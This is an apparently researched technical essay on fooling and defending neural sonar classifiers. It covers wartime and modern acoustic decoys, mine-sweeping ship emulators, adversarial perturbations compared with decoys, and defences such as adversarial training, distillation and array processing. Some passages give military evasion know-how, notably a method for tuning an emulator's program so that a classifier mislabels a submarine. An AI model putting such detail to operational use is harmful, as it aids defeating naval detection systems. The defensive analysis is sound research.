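In September 1943, German U-boats began using torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. Allied escorts responded by towing noisemakers about 180 metres astern. Many consisted of parallel bars or pipes that banged together as water flowed between them. A US Navy analysis, *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, reports that one model, the FXR Mk 4, was 20 to 25 decibels louder than a typical destroyer escort at 5,000 Hz and about 30 decibels louder at 27,500 Hz, where the German T-5 torpedo was most sensitive.

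The T-5 compared the sound level in two channels, one for each side, and turned towards the louder side. It did not check whether the sound resembled a ship, so a noisemaker mainly had to be loud and in the right place. If the noisemaker was 30 decibels louder than the ship at the source and sound spread spherically, the torpedo would have to be about 32 times closer to the ship than to the noisemaker to hear both equally loudly.

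The right place for the noisemaker depended on how the torpedo worked. The torpedo's hydrophones faced forward and were 42 decibels less sensitive to sound from behind. If the torpedo passed over the noisemaker and headed for the ship, the noisemaker's 30-decibel advantage would become a 12-decibel disadvantage at equal distances. By this simple calculation, the ship would become the stronger source once the torpedo was about 36 metres past the noisemaker.

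The British suspected that the T-5 torpedo was most sensitive to sound from ahead, so they towed two noisemakers side by side so that the second could attract a torpedo that had passed the first. US analysts initially assumed that the torpedo was equally sensitive in all directions and chose a single noisemaker. Prisoners' statements seemed to support this assumption but turned out to be false. The Americans measured the T-5's sensitivity only in August 1944, after capturing two of the torpedoes aboard the submarine U-505.

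One noisemaker was enough because of an effect that nobody had planned. In trials that October, the captured torpedoes swung widely as they approached the noisemaker and never passed directly over it. Analysts explained this only after the war. Ship noise peaked about 14 decibels above its average level, while the noise of the banging pipes peaked about 20 decibels above its average. With ship noise, a difference of 2 to 3 decibels between the channels was enough to turn the rudder. With loud pipe noise, the torpedo needed a difference of more than 12 decibels, which its hydrophones couldn't produce at any angle. It therefore kept turning until the noisemaker was far off to one side and the received sound was weaker.

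The pipes also struck each other 90 to 115 times a second, close to the 108 times a second at which the torpedo switched between its channels. This made the torpedo's response more erratic.

The noisemaker defeated the torpedo partly by exploiting a quirk in the torpedo's circuits, much as an adversarial perturbation exploits a quirk in a neural network. The effect was just as specific to one design. When the Allies found a different amplifier in other T-5s, the British worried that those torpedoes might not swing the same way, so they doubled the length of the towline.

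Combat records can't show how well the noisemakers worked because nobody recorded most of the misses. Of 32 probable T-5 hits on escorts and other anti-submarine ships, 7 occurred while the ship was towing a noisemaker and 22 probably occurred without any countermeasure. The trials with captured torpedoes are better evidence. In 20 runs, the noisemakers protected the ship well in all but one, when the noisemaker's output was erratic. However, the noise interfered with the ship's own sonar and gave submarines early warning of the ship's approach.

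The AN/SLQ-25 Nixie does the same job on US and allied warships today. It consists of a towed body and a signal generator on the ship. Its simulated propeller and engine noise attracts passive torpedoes, and some versions also amplify and return the pings of active ones. A Nixie can run continuously because the ship powers it, while expendable devices have batteries that last 6 to 45 minutes, according to The War Zone. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports a $186.4 million US Navy contract for the newest version, the SLQ-25E, which should also protect ships from torpedoes that follow a wake.

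A torpedo or sonar can distinguish a towed decoy from a ship in several ways. The decoy is a single small source and leaves almost no wake, while a ship emits sound from its propellers and from machinery along its hull. The ship also keeps making its own noise while it tows the decoy. If the decoy is 180 metres astern, a receiver one kilometre to the side will find the two about 10 degrees apart. At 20 kilometres they are only half a degree apart, too close for many sonars to separate.

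### Vehicles that imitate a submarine

A submarine can also launch a decoy that imitates it and travels elsewhere. From 1976 until the mid-1990s, the US Navy had the Mobile Submarine Simulator (MOSS), a self-propelled vehicle about 25 centimetres in diameter with no warhead. It played back noise very similar to that of the submarine that launched it and produced a matching sonar echo. An opponent would then have to follow several contacts with the same signature.

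The US Navy now uses the same principle to train its crews. Its *MK 39 Expendable Mobile Anti-Submarine Warfare Training Target (EMATT)* (2023) describes a 91-centimetre, 10-kilogram vehicle that emits steady tones and broadband noise, returns active sonar pulses and follows a programmed course. Crews can set its frequencies and sound levels in advance. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ASW targets that simulate the sounds and behavior of quiet enemy submarines*, it can also manoeuvre automatically when it receives a ping.

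The navy has bought more than 30,000 EMATTs since the 1980s. Shephard Media's *US Navy places major ASW training target order* reports a further contract worth up to $173.18 million, with production possible until 2032. These purchases show that the imitation is useful for training, but not that it would fool an enemy. The crews know they are in an exercise, and the navy's description doesn't report how often they mistake an EMATT for a real submarine.

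A moving decoy is more convincing than a floating noisemaker because its bearing changes and its tones shift as it approaches or recedes. But its small size makes low frequencies difficult to produce, as the section on propagation explained. To produce 160 decibels at 5 Hz, a source would have to displace about 1.8 litres of water on each cycle, a sixth of the EMATT's volume. The absence of strong tones at the lowest propeller frequencies might therefore reveal a decoy. This test would be less useful for distinguishing a decoy from a quiet submarine, whose own low tones might be too faint to detect.

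The decoy's broadband noise must also be modulated at the shaft and blade rates of the submarine it imitates. Steady noise would produce no shaft or blade lines in a DEMON spectrum, and a decoy with lines for five blades would poorly imitate a seven-bladed submarine.

A navy can rarely record foreign submarines, so it might be tempted to use EMATT training targets as examples of the "submarine" class for a neural classifier. The network could then learn the peculiarities of the EMATT, including its missing tones, and label decoys as submarines more confidently than it labels real submarines. This would be the same kind of shortcut as recognising the hydrophone instead of the ship.

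### Returning the sonar's own pulse

A decoy against active sonar has to produce an echo. Germany's wartime Bold decoy was a canister of calcium hydride that U-boats ejected into the sea, where it reacted with the water and released a cloud of hydrogen bubbles for 20 to 25 minutes. The cloud returned a strong echo but didn't travel through the water like a submarine, so an operator who compared the pitch of the echo with that of the original pulse could notice the missing Doppler shift.

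An echo repeater produces its echo electronically. The War Zone reports that towed decoys return a ping at two to three times the amplitude they receive, an increase of 6 to 9.5 decibels. That is close to the 10 decibels assumed for a submarine's echo in the previous section, but a large ship seen side-on can return much more.

The repeater can also add the Doppler shift of a moving target. If the target approaches at speed $v$, the frequency of its echo rises by

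$$\Delta f\approx\frac{2fv}{c}$$

where $f$ is the frequency of the pulse and $c$ the speed of sound. The factor of two appears because the motion affects the sound both on its way to the target and on its way back. For a 25,000 Hz pulse and a target moving at 5 metres per second, the shift is about 167 Hz. The torpedo's own motion shifts every echo, including the repeater's, so the repeater has to add only the part due to the target.

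The Israeli and British SUBSCUT decoy hovers between 10 and 300 metres deep, identifies the type of an incoming torpedo from its pulses, and chooses a response to suit that type, including a Doppler shift. According to The War Zone, Doppler is one of many checks that a torpedo can make before it accepts a target.

A torpedo can make a stricter check by comparing the Doppler shift with the target's movement. A target that recedes at 5 metres per second is 50 metres further away after 10 seconds, so its echo should take 67 milliseconds longer to return. A hovering repeater can imitate this by gradually increasing its delay. To imitate an approaching target, it has to begin with a delay and then shorten it. But the repeater can't change its bearing, so it poorly imitates a target that crosses the torpedo's path. Leonardo's mobile decoy avoids this problem by moving, but The War Zone expects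 it to lure a torpedo away only briefly.

The target's length is another clue. At 500 metres, a 70-metre submarine seen side-on spans about 8 degrees. A single repeater can send delayed copies to make an echo seem longer in range, but they all arrive from one direction. Several repeaters could also imitate the angular width if they had accurate position data and coordinated their replies.

The US Navy evidently considers echoes an important part of the imitation. In a 2014 notice to suppliers, *MK 39 Mod 2 Expendable Mobile Anti-Submarine Warfare (ASW) Training Target (EMATT)*, it asked for about 6,200 units with a feature called "True Echo Repeat", but the notice doesn't describe what the feature does.

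The US Navy's ADC Mk 4, a 54-kilogram jammer, emits tones that produce several new false targets every second. Each one restarts the torpedo's verification process, so the torpedo circles the jammer checking them. The sound doesn't have to pass as a submarine for long, because the jammer exploits the way the torpedo's program checks contacts. This makes it more like an adversarial attack than most decoys are, and easier to defeat with new software. Britain's Spearfish and most other modern torpedoes already have modes to counter such jammers.

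### Sweeping mines by imitating a ship

An influence mine explodes when its sensors detect a ship's sound, magnetic field or effect on water pressure. A minesweeper can detonate the mine at a safe distance by towing a device that the sensors register as a ship. Thales' *CIS Acoustic Sweeps* (2025), a manufacturer's data sheet, distinguishes two approaches. In mine-setting mode, the crew produces whatever signal will trigger a known type of mine. In target-setting mode, also called emulation, the crew reproduces the signature of a ship that the mine is meant to attack.

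These two modes differ in much the same way as a perturbation and a decoy. Mine-setting mode can use a crude signal but requires knowledge of the receiver. Emulation requires knowledge of the ship but works on mines whose settings are unknown. The data sheet associates mine-setting mode with obsolescent mines and emulation with modern ones.

Australia introduced the first operational emulation sweep in 1993, according to *Australian Minesweeping and Support System (AMASS)* by DST Group, the country's defence research agency. Small vessels tow permanent magnets and water-driven sound generators arranged to imitate various classes of ship. Britain used a related system against Manta mines at the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr in 2003, but DST Group doesn't report how many mines the system detonated.

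Later generators allow much finer control of the sound. Thales's Advanced Acoustic Generator (AAG) produces broadband noise from below 5 Hz to above 30,000 Hz, with programmable tones. The crew can load a new program just before deployment or select a stored one by remote control during the mission. Thales considers it very good at imitating warships up to a medium-sized destroyer.

Imitating larger ships requires lower frequencies, which some mines use to choose between targets, as Australian Defence Magazine's *DSTO to trial new mine sweeping technology* explains. For these ships, Thales built a second generator, the IAAG, with two pistons 75 centimetres across and fundamental tones from 5 to 40 Hz. At 5 Hz, each piston would have to move about 2 millimetres to produce 160 decibels and 2 centimetres to produce 180. The IAAG weighs 1,210 kilograms, compared with 222 for the AAG, and nothing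 similar would fit in an EMATT.

Thales recommends towing two generators, one amidships and one aft, to reproduce the hull's resonances and the propeller's blade rate. A modern mine that measures distance by passive sonar may recognise a single generator as a point source. This test is easy at close range. Engines and a propeller 60 metres apart are separated by about 62 degrees when measured from a mine 50 metres to the side of the ship, but by only 0.7 degrees from a seabed sensor 5 kilometres away, so one generator might be enough against the distant sensor.

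Mines can detect magnetic fields and pressure changes as well as sound. AMASS imitates magnetic and acoustic signatures, but its small magnets and generators don't reproduce the pressure change under a large hull. A mine can also be set to detonate only if the signals appear in the right order and last for a plausible time. The National Research Council's *Mine Warfare* (1997) reported that designers had already made mine logic more resistant to countermeasures.

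If imitation fails, the same equipment can still jam the mine. Thales' *Cable Powered Advanced Acoustic Generator* (2025) describes a model that can do both. The Australian Department of Defence's *Tech paves way for future anti-mine capabilities* (2021) reports that Australian navy personnel took part that year in a demonstration of a much smaller device, which simulates magnetic and acoustic signatures to jam or confuse a mine's firing circuit.

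### Decoys and perturbations compared

A perturbation's main advantage is its low power. In one example from Bassett and colleagues' simulation, described earlier, the emitter was about 20 decibels weaker than the submarine. The FXR Mk 4 noisemaker was 20 to 30 decibels louder than the ship that towed it, so relative to the vessel each protected, it used 10,000 to 100,000 times as much power as the emitter. The simulation probably makes the attack look easier than it would be, but even a perturbation 20 decibels stronger would be no louder than the submarine.

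The difference matters most to a vessel that wants to stay hidden. A submarine posing as a trawler has to be about as loud as a trawler. If this makes it 30 decibels louder, a sonar can detect it from about 32 times as far away, assuming spherical spreading. The submarine then has to rely on the disguise because it has given up quietness, its best protection.

Decoy designers need to know how the target sounds, and the T-5 story shows that knowing the receiver's frequency band and direction of greatest sensitivity also helps. They don't need a neural network's weights or a good substitute model. Retraining the network may make a perturbation ineffective, but it will help against a good emulator only if the training data contain some difference between the emulator and a real ship.

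A weak perturbation leaves the ship's own tones in place, so an experienced human analyst who examines the contact could still identify it correctly. A good emulator misleads the analyst as well as the classifier. An analyst who hears a loud masker or noisemaker knows immediately that someone is using a countermeasure, but may not notice a perturbation.

Echoes and changes in distance also favour imitation over adversarial perturbation. A useful ship classifier has to recognise cargo ships despite these distortions, so it will probably also classify distorted cargo ship noise from an emulator as a cargo ship. Improving the classifier's performance at sea could even make the emulator more effective. Perturbations lack this advantage because nobody trained the network to respond to them consistently.

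With several receivers, an emulator sounds like a ship at each one, and the bearings cross at the emulator's true position. A perturbation played from a separate emitter is harder to make work because its strength relative to the target's sound varies between receivers. If the emitter is 100 metres from one hydrophone and 5 kilometres from another, its received level differs by 34 decibels under spherical spreading. Mounting the emitter on the target mostly removes the variation in relative strength, but phase and echoes still differ between receivers.

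Multiple receivers reveal a weakness of decoys that operate away from the target, because these decoys add a false contact without changing the real one. If the defender detects both, the decoy has gained time and divided the defender's attention, but the submarine still has its correct label. An onboard perturbation could change that label without creating a second contact.

### RAND's case for simpler methods

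In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study by the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to the US military than academic work implied. They found that simpler methods were often cheaper, more practical and more effective. The study covered cameras, radar and intercepted speech, but not sonar.

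In one experiment, researchers attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patches had reduced detection to nearly zero in digital tests, but in the real footage they stopped working above about 30 metres, where the camera could no longer resolve their patterns clearly. The researchers had full knowledge of the target models, so an actual attacker would probably have done worse.

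The speech experiment is closest to passive sonar. The researchers altered recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers and measured how often a neural network identified the right person.

| Change to the recording | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 82 |
| Lower volume | 75 |
| Computed perturbation (Carlini-Wagner) | 70 |
| Added static | 56 |
| Lower sampling rate | 32 |

Reducing the sampling rate by 10% seriously harmed identification, although people couldn't hear the difference. A ship can also simply slow down. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* estimates that slowing from 15 to 7 knots reduced a torpedo's homing range to about a fifth, though it left the ship more exposed to ordinary torpedoes.

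The speech comparison was unfair, however, because the team computed the perturbation to fool a system that transcribes speech, then tested it on one that identifies speakers. The 70% figure measures a side effect of the attack. The researchers found that the attack could succeed every time against the transcription system. They also didn't match the strength of the static to that of the perturbation, so the table can't show which method does more damage for a given amount of added sound.

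Some of the study's other results suggest that attacks can work well. On small photographs, a white-box attack reduced a classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8%, and an attacker without the training data or the correct design still reduced it to 18%. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the images were unusually uniform, which would have made a good substitute model easy to train. They also cite FAKEBOB, a black-box attack on speaker recognition that succeeded 70% to 100% of the time when played through the air. However, such tests usually take place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker beside the microphone. The later radio attack on drone detectors, described above, is stronger evidence that computed signals can work outside a simulation.

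The simple changes were also easier to notice. When the team plotted basic properties of the recordings, static, lower volume and a lower sampling rate each formed a distinct group, while the computed perturbation was much harder to separate from normal speech. This matters because a defender who noticed the sampling-rate attack could respond by training on several rates.

The RAND team left decoys for future work, so the study can't establish that decoys are better than perturbations. But its argument about radar applies well to sonar. An emitter that can place false information anywhere in a radar image could mislead both people and software, so using it only to fool the software makes little sense. Likewise, a crew with a good echo repeater should usually imitate a submarine convincingly instead of adding a pattern that affects one network.

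The strongest reply to RAND's conclusion is that in some systems a person sees only what the software selects. In the first phase of Britain's Atlantic Bastion, algorithms sort the data before people analyse it. If a perturbation makes the algorithm discard a submarine as background, an analyst may never look at the contact. The attacker then gains nothing from fooling a human, and a quiet signal is better than a convincing but loud one. Whether RAND's conclusion holds for a sonar network therefore depends largely on how many contacts its operators check for themselves.

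### An emulator tuned against a network

An attacker could combine the two methods by adjusting an emulator's program to suit a neural classifier. The earlier method of averaging the loss over many simulated channels would work here too, with two changes. First, the attack is targeted, so the search looks for settings that make the network output a chosen class, such as "cargo ship". Second, the search considers only tone strengths and band levels that could plausibly belong to a real cargo ship, so it has to find the version of a cargo ship that the network classifies most reliably, rather than a strange noise that happens to work.

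The attacker has only 32 numbers to adjust (12 tone strengths and 20 band levels), compared with 80,000 samples in a five-second recording. An attacker who could see only a substitute network's outputs could estimate the effect of each setting with 33 trials per channel, one for the starting program and one for each change. The AAG's crew can already load new programs shortly before use, so the method wouldn't require a new kind of sound source.

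Tuning would add little to a perfect emulator, because a good classifier should already label it as the ship it imitates, but it would be more useful for an imperfect one. If a small source can't produce a ship's lowest tones, the search could show whether the network relies on them and which other features might compensate. If the tuning failed on the real network, the emulator would still sound roughly like a cargo ship.

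The emulator also has to mask the submarine's own noise. A tone from the submarine that stands 10 decibels above the emulator's noise in a narrow filter remains visible to an analyst, however the network classifies the signal. Public recordings contain many cargo ships but very few trawlers, so a plausible range of settings is harder to define for imitating a trawler.

None of the sonar attack studies in earlier sections tests a decoy or emulator against a neural classifier. The public descriptions of Nixie, the EMATT and the Thales generators don't mention such a test either, though navies may have run one in secret. Such a test would need little new equipment, since Lockheed Martin has made both the EMATT and SensorMAX, the classifier that the US Navy tried out near Hawaii in 2026.

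A useful trial would compare an emulator's standard program, a program tuned against a particular network, and random settings of the same loudness, with a recording of a real ship as a control. Researchers would play all four through the same source at several distances, then test them on human analysts and on networks not used in the tuning. If the tuned program beat the standard one only on the network used to design it, an attacker would do better to use the standard program.

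## Defences and how far they have been tested

In many sonar papers, "adversarial" refers to methods that involve no attacker. It often refers to a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces artificial recordings and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. It can also refer to domain adaptation, which trains a classifier to ignore recording conditions. Counting these papers as work on defences would greatly overstate how much of that work exists.

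The 2024 multi-task study by Xie and colleagues is a good example. Its title promises robustness, but the robustness is to distance, water depth and wind. The team gave a ship classifier a second output that estimates one of these conditions from the same internal features. For distance, it only has to decide whether the ship is within 50 metres. In the usual form of this method, the objective is

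$$\min_{\phi,\,c}\ \max_{d}\ \big[L_{\mathrm{type}}(\phi,c)-\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{cond}}(\phi,d)\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the shared part of the network, $c$ the output for ship type, $d$ the output for the condition and $\lambda$ a weight. Output $d$ tries to estimate the condition, while the shared part tries to make that impossible without losing the ship type. The "adversary" is therefore a part of the defender's own network.

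This training could remove some of the shortcuts described earlier, such as recognising tugs by the wind noise in their recordings. But an attacker can compute a gradient through this network as easily as through any other, and the study doesn't test whether the attacker would need a larger perturbation to fool it.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the right answers for the attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

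$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack that looks for the most harmful change $\delta$ in a permitted set $\mathcal S$. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the average loss under that attack. In practice, the trainer runs several steps of PGD on each batch and then updates the weights once. With ten PGD steps, training needs about 11 times as many gradient calculations as usual.

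If the loss were small for every change in $\mathcal S$, no permitted attack could succeed. PGD can't prove that the loss is always small, because it may miss the worst change. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images, and the runs for each image reached nearly the same loss. Any much worse changes are therefore hard to find with gradients.

The main drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual test lets an attacker change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. The 98 robust networks in this test averaged 87.5% accuracy without an attack and 53.4% with one. Ordinary networks of the same or a similar design were about 7.6 percentage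 points more accurate without an attack. On a harder collection with 100 classes, the gap was 17.5 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 network reached 93.6% without an attack and 75.3% with one. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 reached 46% under attack.

These averages imply that the robust network makes fewer errors overall only when more than about one input in eight is an attack, assuming attacks always fool the ordinary network. Attacks on sonar will probably be much rarer than that, so the defence makes sense only for a navy that considers missing one submarine far worse than mislabelling many trawlers.

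There is little evidence from underwater sound about how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. It reduced the accuracy of Kurtin and Yu's whale detector by up to 6%, and the retrained detectors in *ROSAR* missed many more harbour walls. Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for ship noise. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of radar images, notes that adversarial training often requires wider or deeper networks. Computing power could therefore also be a problem on a small underwater vehicle.

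The choice of $\mathcal S$ is especially important for sonar. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training doesn't protect against kinds of attack that weren't used in the training. If $\mathcal S$ contains every small edit to a spectrogram, training makes the network less accurate in order to resist edits that are almost impossible to make at sea, such as erasing a tone. The network may still fail when an emitter makes a few quiet bands much louder. A defence against physical attacks could instead train on sounds that a real source can emit, each passed through a simulated channel.

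### Defensive distillation on naval recordings

Defensive distillation tries to make a network less sensitive to small changes. The last layer of a classifier turns its raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities with a function called softmax, which can include a temperature $T$:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, such as 100, then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first's probabilities at that temperature. In use, the second network runs at a temperature of 1, where its scores are about 100 times larger than usual, so it is almost completely certain of every answer. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), which introduced the method, reports that distillation can shrink the gradients by a factor of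 up to $10^{30}$.

Faria and Souza Filho (2024), in *Classificação robusta de sinais de sonar passivo*, tested the method on noise from 28 ships in eight classes, recorded on a Brazilian Navy acoustic range. Their network classified single lines of a spectrogram, each with 557 numbers, and they used about a tenth of the 29,277 lines for testing. The attacks were white-box FGSM and PGD with a limit of 0.6, which they consider strong. They also tried a shortcut without distillation, training the network normally and lowering the temperature only when using it. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the classes, in per cent.

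| Method | Temperature in training | Temperature in use | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 100 | 1 | not given | 96.2 | 94.7 |
| Shortcut | 1 | 0.01 | 97.3 | 97.1 | 95.3 |
| Shortcut | 1 | 0.1 | 97.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| Shortcut | 1 | 0.2 | 96.9 | 37.2 | 35.9 |

At a temperature of 0.01, the shortcut did slightly better than distillation with half the computation. Faria and Souza Filho present it as an effective defence for already-trained classifiers.

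But the shortcut can't have made the network more robust. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 multiplies all the scores by 100 without changing their order, so the network gives every input the same label as before. Any perturbation that fools the original network also fools the defended one. The small differences in accuracy without an attack presumably come from separate training runs.

The lower temperature only makes the perturbation harder for these two attacks to find. The gradient of the loss with respect to a score is $(p_i-y_i)/T$, where $y_i$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Suppose the true class leads the runner-up by 5 points. At a temperature of 1, the runner-up's probability is about 0.7%. At 0.01, the lead grows to 500 and the probability falls to about $10^{-217}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is then also zero, so FGSM leaves the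 input unchanged.

At a temperature of 0.1, the second most likely class has a probability of about $2\times10^{-22}$. Because this is not zero and FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, the attack can still work. Fewer inputs have a large enough lead to stop it, which probably explains why accuracy falls in the last two rows of the table.

### Attackers who know the defence

Carlini and Wagner had found this problem on images eight years earlier, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). They divided a distilled network's scores by the temperature before computing the gradient, and made two other small changes to an existing attack. The modified attack made the network classify 96.4% of handwritten digits as a wrong digit they had chosen, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network.

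Their fuller study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which appeared at a conference in 2017, uses raw scores instead of probabilities. To make the network choose class $t$, the attack looks for a small change that reduces

$$g(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}z_i(x')-z_t(x'),\ 0\Big)$$

where $x'$ is the altered input. This reaches zero when $t$ has the highest score, and the temperature plays no part in it. The attack succeeded every time on distilled networks for both digits and small photographs. By one common measure, the average perturbation had to be about 25% larger for the digits and 80% larger for the photographs than on ordinary networks.

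The sonar study didn't test the defence against an attacker who knows about it. Its attacker had the network's weights but computed the gradients through the altered softmax. An attacker who knew about the shortcut would set the temperature back to 1. This recovers the original network, whose accuracy Faria and Souza Filho say falls drastically under FGSM and PGD, though they give no figure. The outcome for the distilled version is less certain, because Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM still failed after they corrected for the temperature, and they couldn't explain why. Researchers should therefore test that version with the attack on raw scores. Faria and Souza Filho cite neither of the two studies, and they leave other attacks for future work.

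The results on photographs are another warning sign. The distilled CIFAR-10 network withstood PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.8. If this limit applies to the rescaled images described in the paper, it is about 50 brightness levels, or six times the usual limit. Even at the usual limit, the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison gets a quarter of its answers wrong. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) recommends checking that accuracy approaches zero when the perturbation is large enough. If it doesn't, the attack is probably failing for a technical reason. An attack that takes repeated steps should also do more damage than a single-step attack, and an attack with full access to the network should do more than one developed on another model.

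Many other defences have failed in a similar way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports attacks that circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more, whose inventors had tried to attack them. No single method worked on all thirteen, so passing a fixed set of attacks doesn't show that a defence is robust. Standard attacks can still expose exaggerated claims. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), when researchers re-tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, they found that most had been overrated by more than 10 points.

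### Resistance to noise

Two other methods make sonar networks more resistant to noise, which is a different property from resistance to attack. Xie, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Advancing Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition via Adaptive Data Pruning and Smoothness-Inducing Regularization*, added random noise to ship recordings and penalised the network for changing its answer:

$$L_{\mathrm{total}}=L(p,y)+\alpha\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)+\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,p)\big]$$

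Here $p$ is the set of probabilities for the original recording, $\tilde p$ is the set for the noisy copy, and KL measures the difference between them. The weight $\alpha$ worked best at 2. On nine ShipsEar classes, the penalty raised accuracy with Mel spectrograms from 77.1% to 82.8%, and also removing near-identical training segments raised it to 88.8%. On DeepShip, the penalty alone added 0.4 to 2.2 points, depending on the type of spectrogram.

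The team measured these gains in accuracy on ordinary recordings and didn't test an attack. Based on the calculation for the simple classifier in the first section, a network could withstand noise as strong as the normal variation in the data and still fail against a computed perturbation 48 decibels weaker.

The method would become a real defence if the trainer used PGD to find the noisy copy that changes the model's answer most. This would be close to TRADES, an established form of adversarial training. Even TRADES needs careful testing, because *Auto-ART* reports that some TRADES settings also hide the gradient from an attack.

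The Noise Adversarial Network of Ma and colleagues is a small extra network that sets how much noise to add inside an object detector during training. The noise is random and imitates echoes scattered by the seabed. The two networks train together to reduce the detector's errors, so no part of the system searches for the most harmful change.

Adding this network and a second source of noise near the detector's input raised mean average precision (average precision over the classes) from 81.7% to 90.6%. Under the strongest artificial speckle, the full system scored 87.3%, compared with 29.2% for the standard detector. Such tolerance of speckle would be useful on a survey vehicle, but it is weak evidence of robustness to a computed perturbation. The test was also small, with 1,200 images cropped from 48 originals showing shipwrecks, plane wreckage and corpses.

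Filtering the input or adding noise to it during use may also weaken a perturbation. *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth* (2025) reports that a lower sampling rate, added noise and smoothing only moderately reduced the precision of an attack on detectors of everyday sounds.

Noise can provide a mathematical guarantee in a method called randomised smoothing. The system classifies many noisy copies of an input and chooses the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the winning class has a probability of at least $q$ across the copies, no perturbation smaller than

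$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

can change the answer. $R$ limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $q=0.9$, $R$ is 0.64. Spread evenly over the 65,536 cells in Feng and colleagues' spectrograms, this allows a change of only 0.0025 per cell. To cover their largest step of 0.06, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 12, which would bury the ship.

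A better approach for sonar might be to vary the input in realistic ways. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) describes a system that generates several views of a target in a radar image and combines the classifier's answers for those views. The system was more accurate than randomised smoothing, both with and without an attack. A sonar version could combine answers over several simulated distances and sets of echoes.

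### Separating the ship from the emitter

An array of hydrophones can use the direction of a sound, which an attacker may find harder to control than its spectrum. The system delays each hydrophone's signal so that sound from one direction lines up, then adds the signals. The width of the resulting beam in radians is roughly

$$\Delta\theta\approx\frac{\lambda}{D}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $D$ the length of the array. At 300 Hz, a 100-metre array has a beam of 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. At a distance of 5 kilometres, it can separate sources about 250 metres apart.

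When an array that weights all its hydrophones equally is steered at the ship, it weakens sound from an emitter outside its main beam by about 13 decibels or more. A perturbation that reaches the array at a tenth of the amplitude of the ship's sound, or 20 decibels below it, then enters the classifier at least about 33 decibels below the ship's sound. The attacker can turn up the emitter to compensate, but the emitter may then appear as a separate contact.

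An emitter stays in the beam if it is beside the ship or, as in Bassett and colleagues' simulation, directly between the ship and the array. Arrays also give little protection at low frequencies because the beam is wider. At 20 Hz, the beam of the same 100-metre array is about 43 degrees wide.

Perturbations can also mislead direction-finding networks, and calculating the direction with a conventional method is safer than using another neural network. *T-ADD* (2025) presents a defence for direction-finding networks. *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing* (2025) combines a network's quick estimate with a classical statistical test. In simulations, the test remained accurate under perturbations that misled the network.

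Hydrophones at different places could separate an emitter from a ship even if both are in one array's beam, because their sounds arrive with different delays. With a bandwidth of 1,000 Hz, comparing two hydrophones' signals can in principle resolve delays one millisecond apart, equivalent to 1.5 metres of travel. However, each source appears as a peak in this comparison, and an emitter with a tenth of the ship's amplitude produces a peak only a hundredth as high. Echoes add more peaks. The hydrophones' positions also have to be known accurately, and Omeke and colleagues report that currents carry sensors along at speeds from centimetres to metres per second. At 10 centimetres per second, a free-floating sensor moves 6 metres in a minute.

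A simpler check is to compare the labels from several hydrophones. Suppose there are two classes and an attack has an independent 70% chance of working at each of three hydrophones. It fools all three 34% of the time, and the labels disagree 63% of the time, which could raise an alarm. But if the classifier is only 80% accurate without an attack and its errors are independent, the labels disagree 48% of the time anyway. This check therefore needs a very accurate classifier. It may also fail against an emitter on the ship, which could fool every hydrophone at once.

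### Checks over time and against other evidence

A ship running steadily sounds much the same from one half-minute to the next, as Xie and colleagues illustrate in their smoothness study. If the classifier's label changes while the machinery tones stay the same, the operator has reason to look more closely. The defender can also randomise when each segment starts, so that an attacker can't time a perturbation to match the segment. A repeating sound that works at any starting time could get past both defences.

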